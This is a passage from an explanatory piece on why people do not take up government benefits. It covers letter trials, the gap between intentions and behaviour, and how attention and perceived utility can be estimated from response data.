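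One of the six trials shows why an office needs a comparison group. It covered about 204,000 households that had not filed a return in the previous three years. About 2.4% of them claimed the credit, but a comparison with households that got no letter showed that the letter had no measurable effect. An office that had written to all of them might have mistaken those claims for a small response to its letter.

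In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably entitled to food assistance but did not receive it. These people were already enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, so they had dealt with a similar office before. Over nine months, 6% of those who heard nothing enrolled in food assistance, compared with 11% of those who got information and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. Information alone was therefore enough for some people, while others seem to have also needed the application to take less work.

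### Intentions that come to nothing

Even someone who considers an offer and decides to accept it may not follow through. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran measured this gap in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). They combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intentions to do something, such as exercise more, and then measured what they did. On average, the treated groups' intentions were 0.66 standard deviations stronger than the comparison groups', but their behaviour differed by only 0.36 standard deviations.

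The experiments are better evidence than a correlation between intentions and behaviour, which could arise because people who already exercise also intend to. But they don't prove intentions caused the whole change, because a treatment can also change behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do something.

A modeller can add a third stage:

P(act) = P(consider) × P(decide to act if considered) × P(carry it out if decided).

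If 40% of recipients consider a letter, half of them decide to claim and a third of those send in the form, 6.7% of recipients respond. A softmax model fitted to the forms that arrive would give claiming a utility of −2.6, although the people who considered the letter were indifferent on average. Failure to send in the form after deciding to claim may also explain part of the gap between how many people said they would apply for Pension Credit and how many did so after the letter.

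The remedies at this stage also differ. Bhargava and Manoli cite an experiment on flu vaccination in which significantly more people got the vaccine if their letter included a prompt to write down when they planned to go to the clinic. The prompt added no information about how good the vaccine was. It probably helped people who had already decided to go but might otherwise have forgotten or put it off.

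### What response rates cannot show

Perceived utility can explain any response rate if the modeller is free to choose the beliefs. With full attention and β = 1, a 2% response rate requires a perceived utility of −3.9. If people value the benefit at 10 and the work at −5, they must put their chance of success at 11%. If they value the work at −8 instead, the chance must be 41%. If they value the benefit at 20 and the work at −5, it must be about 6%. All three sets of beliefs fit the data perfectly. So does a group in which only 4% consider the offer, if those who do put their chance at 50% and value the benefit at 10 and the work at −5.

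Economists call this an identification problem. Each explanation suggests a different letter, but we can't tell from the response rate which explanation is right. A modeller who picks the beliefs after seeing the result can make the model fit any result, so the fit doesn't test the model.

*Inattention to States and Characteristics* (Engh, 2026) shows that the problem can remain even when a researcher knows which choice was right for each person. In its example, buyers choose between two insurance contracts. Those at high risk should take the one with high coverage, and those at low risk should take the other. One buyer knows his own risk but not which contract has high coverage, and another knows neither. In the standard rational inattention model, learning which contract to pick is equally difficult for both, so they choose correctly equally often. A government that wants people to choose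 better would need to know whether they misunderstand the contracts or their own health risks, because each calls for a different policy.

Choices alone can sometimes separate attention from utility. Suppose customers can stay with their electricity company or move to a single rival. Under softmax, only the difference in price matters, so the company should lose as many customers if it raises its price by £1 as it would if the rival cut its price by £1. If people see their own bills but not the rival's prices, the rise will have a larger effect than the cut. Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl used such asymmetries to estimate attention in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), and checked the method in a laboratory experiment where they knew which options people had considered.

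Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied their model, which allows for inattention, to a possible Medicare Part D policy in which the government would automatically move people to cheaper drug plans but let them move back. A model that assumes full attention treats people's past inertia as a strong wish to avoid switching, so it predicts that many would go back and the policy would achieve little. Allowing for inattention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl predicted large benefits if the government moved only people who would save at least $300.

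A letter with a single offer and no prices to vary doesn't provide such asymmetries, so an office has to measure more than whether people respond. It can record who opens an online message, who starts a form and who finishes it. For paper letters, it can ask a random sample of recipients whether they remember the letter, whether they think they qualify and how much they expect to get. It should collect these data before fitting the model, then check whether the measured beliefs predict who responds.

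People answering surveys may not know what beliefs lie behind their decisions or may find them hard to put into words, so Dean and Neligh inferred beliefs from choices instead. They could do this because they knew how many red balls were on each screen. *Random consideration and choice* (Horan, 2019) also points out that researchers often can't observe people choosing nothing. A shop's records, for example, leave out everyone who walked past. An office can avoid this by keeping a list of everyone it writes to, but it still can't tell whether someone who didn't reply rejected the letter or never opened it.

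Such an office may also know, or later learn, which recipients were entitled, as the department did in the Pension Credit trial. In the rational inattention example, claiming was worth 2 to people who were entitled and −1 to people who weren't. The ratio of the first group's odds of claiming to the second's is exp(3/λ), whatever people believed beforehand. The office could therefore use this ratio to estimate λ, the cost of information, and then use the overall response to estimate how likely people thought they were to qualify. If many people never open the letter, the calculation goes wrong, because their silence lowers the response in both groups and the office would think people had doubted they qualified.
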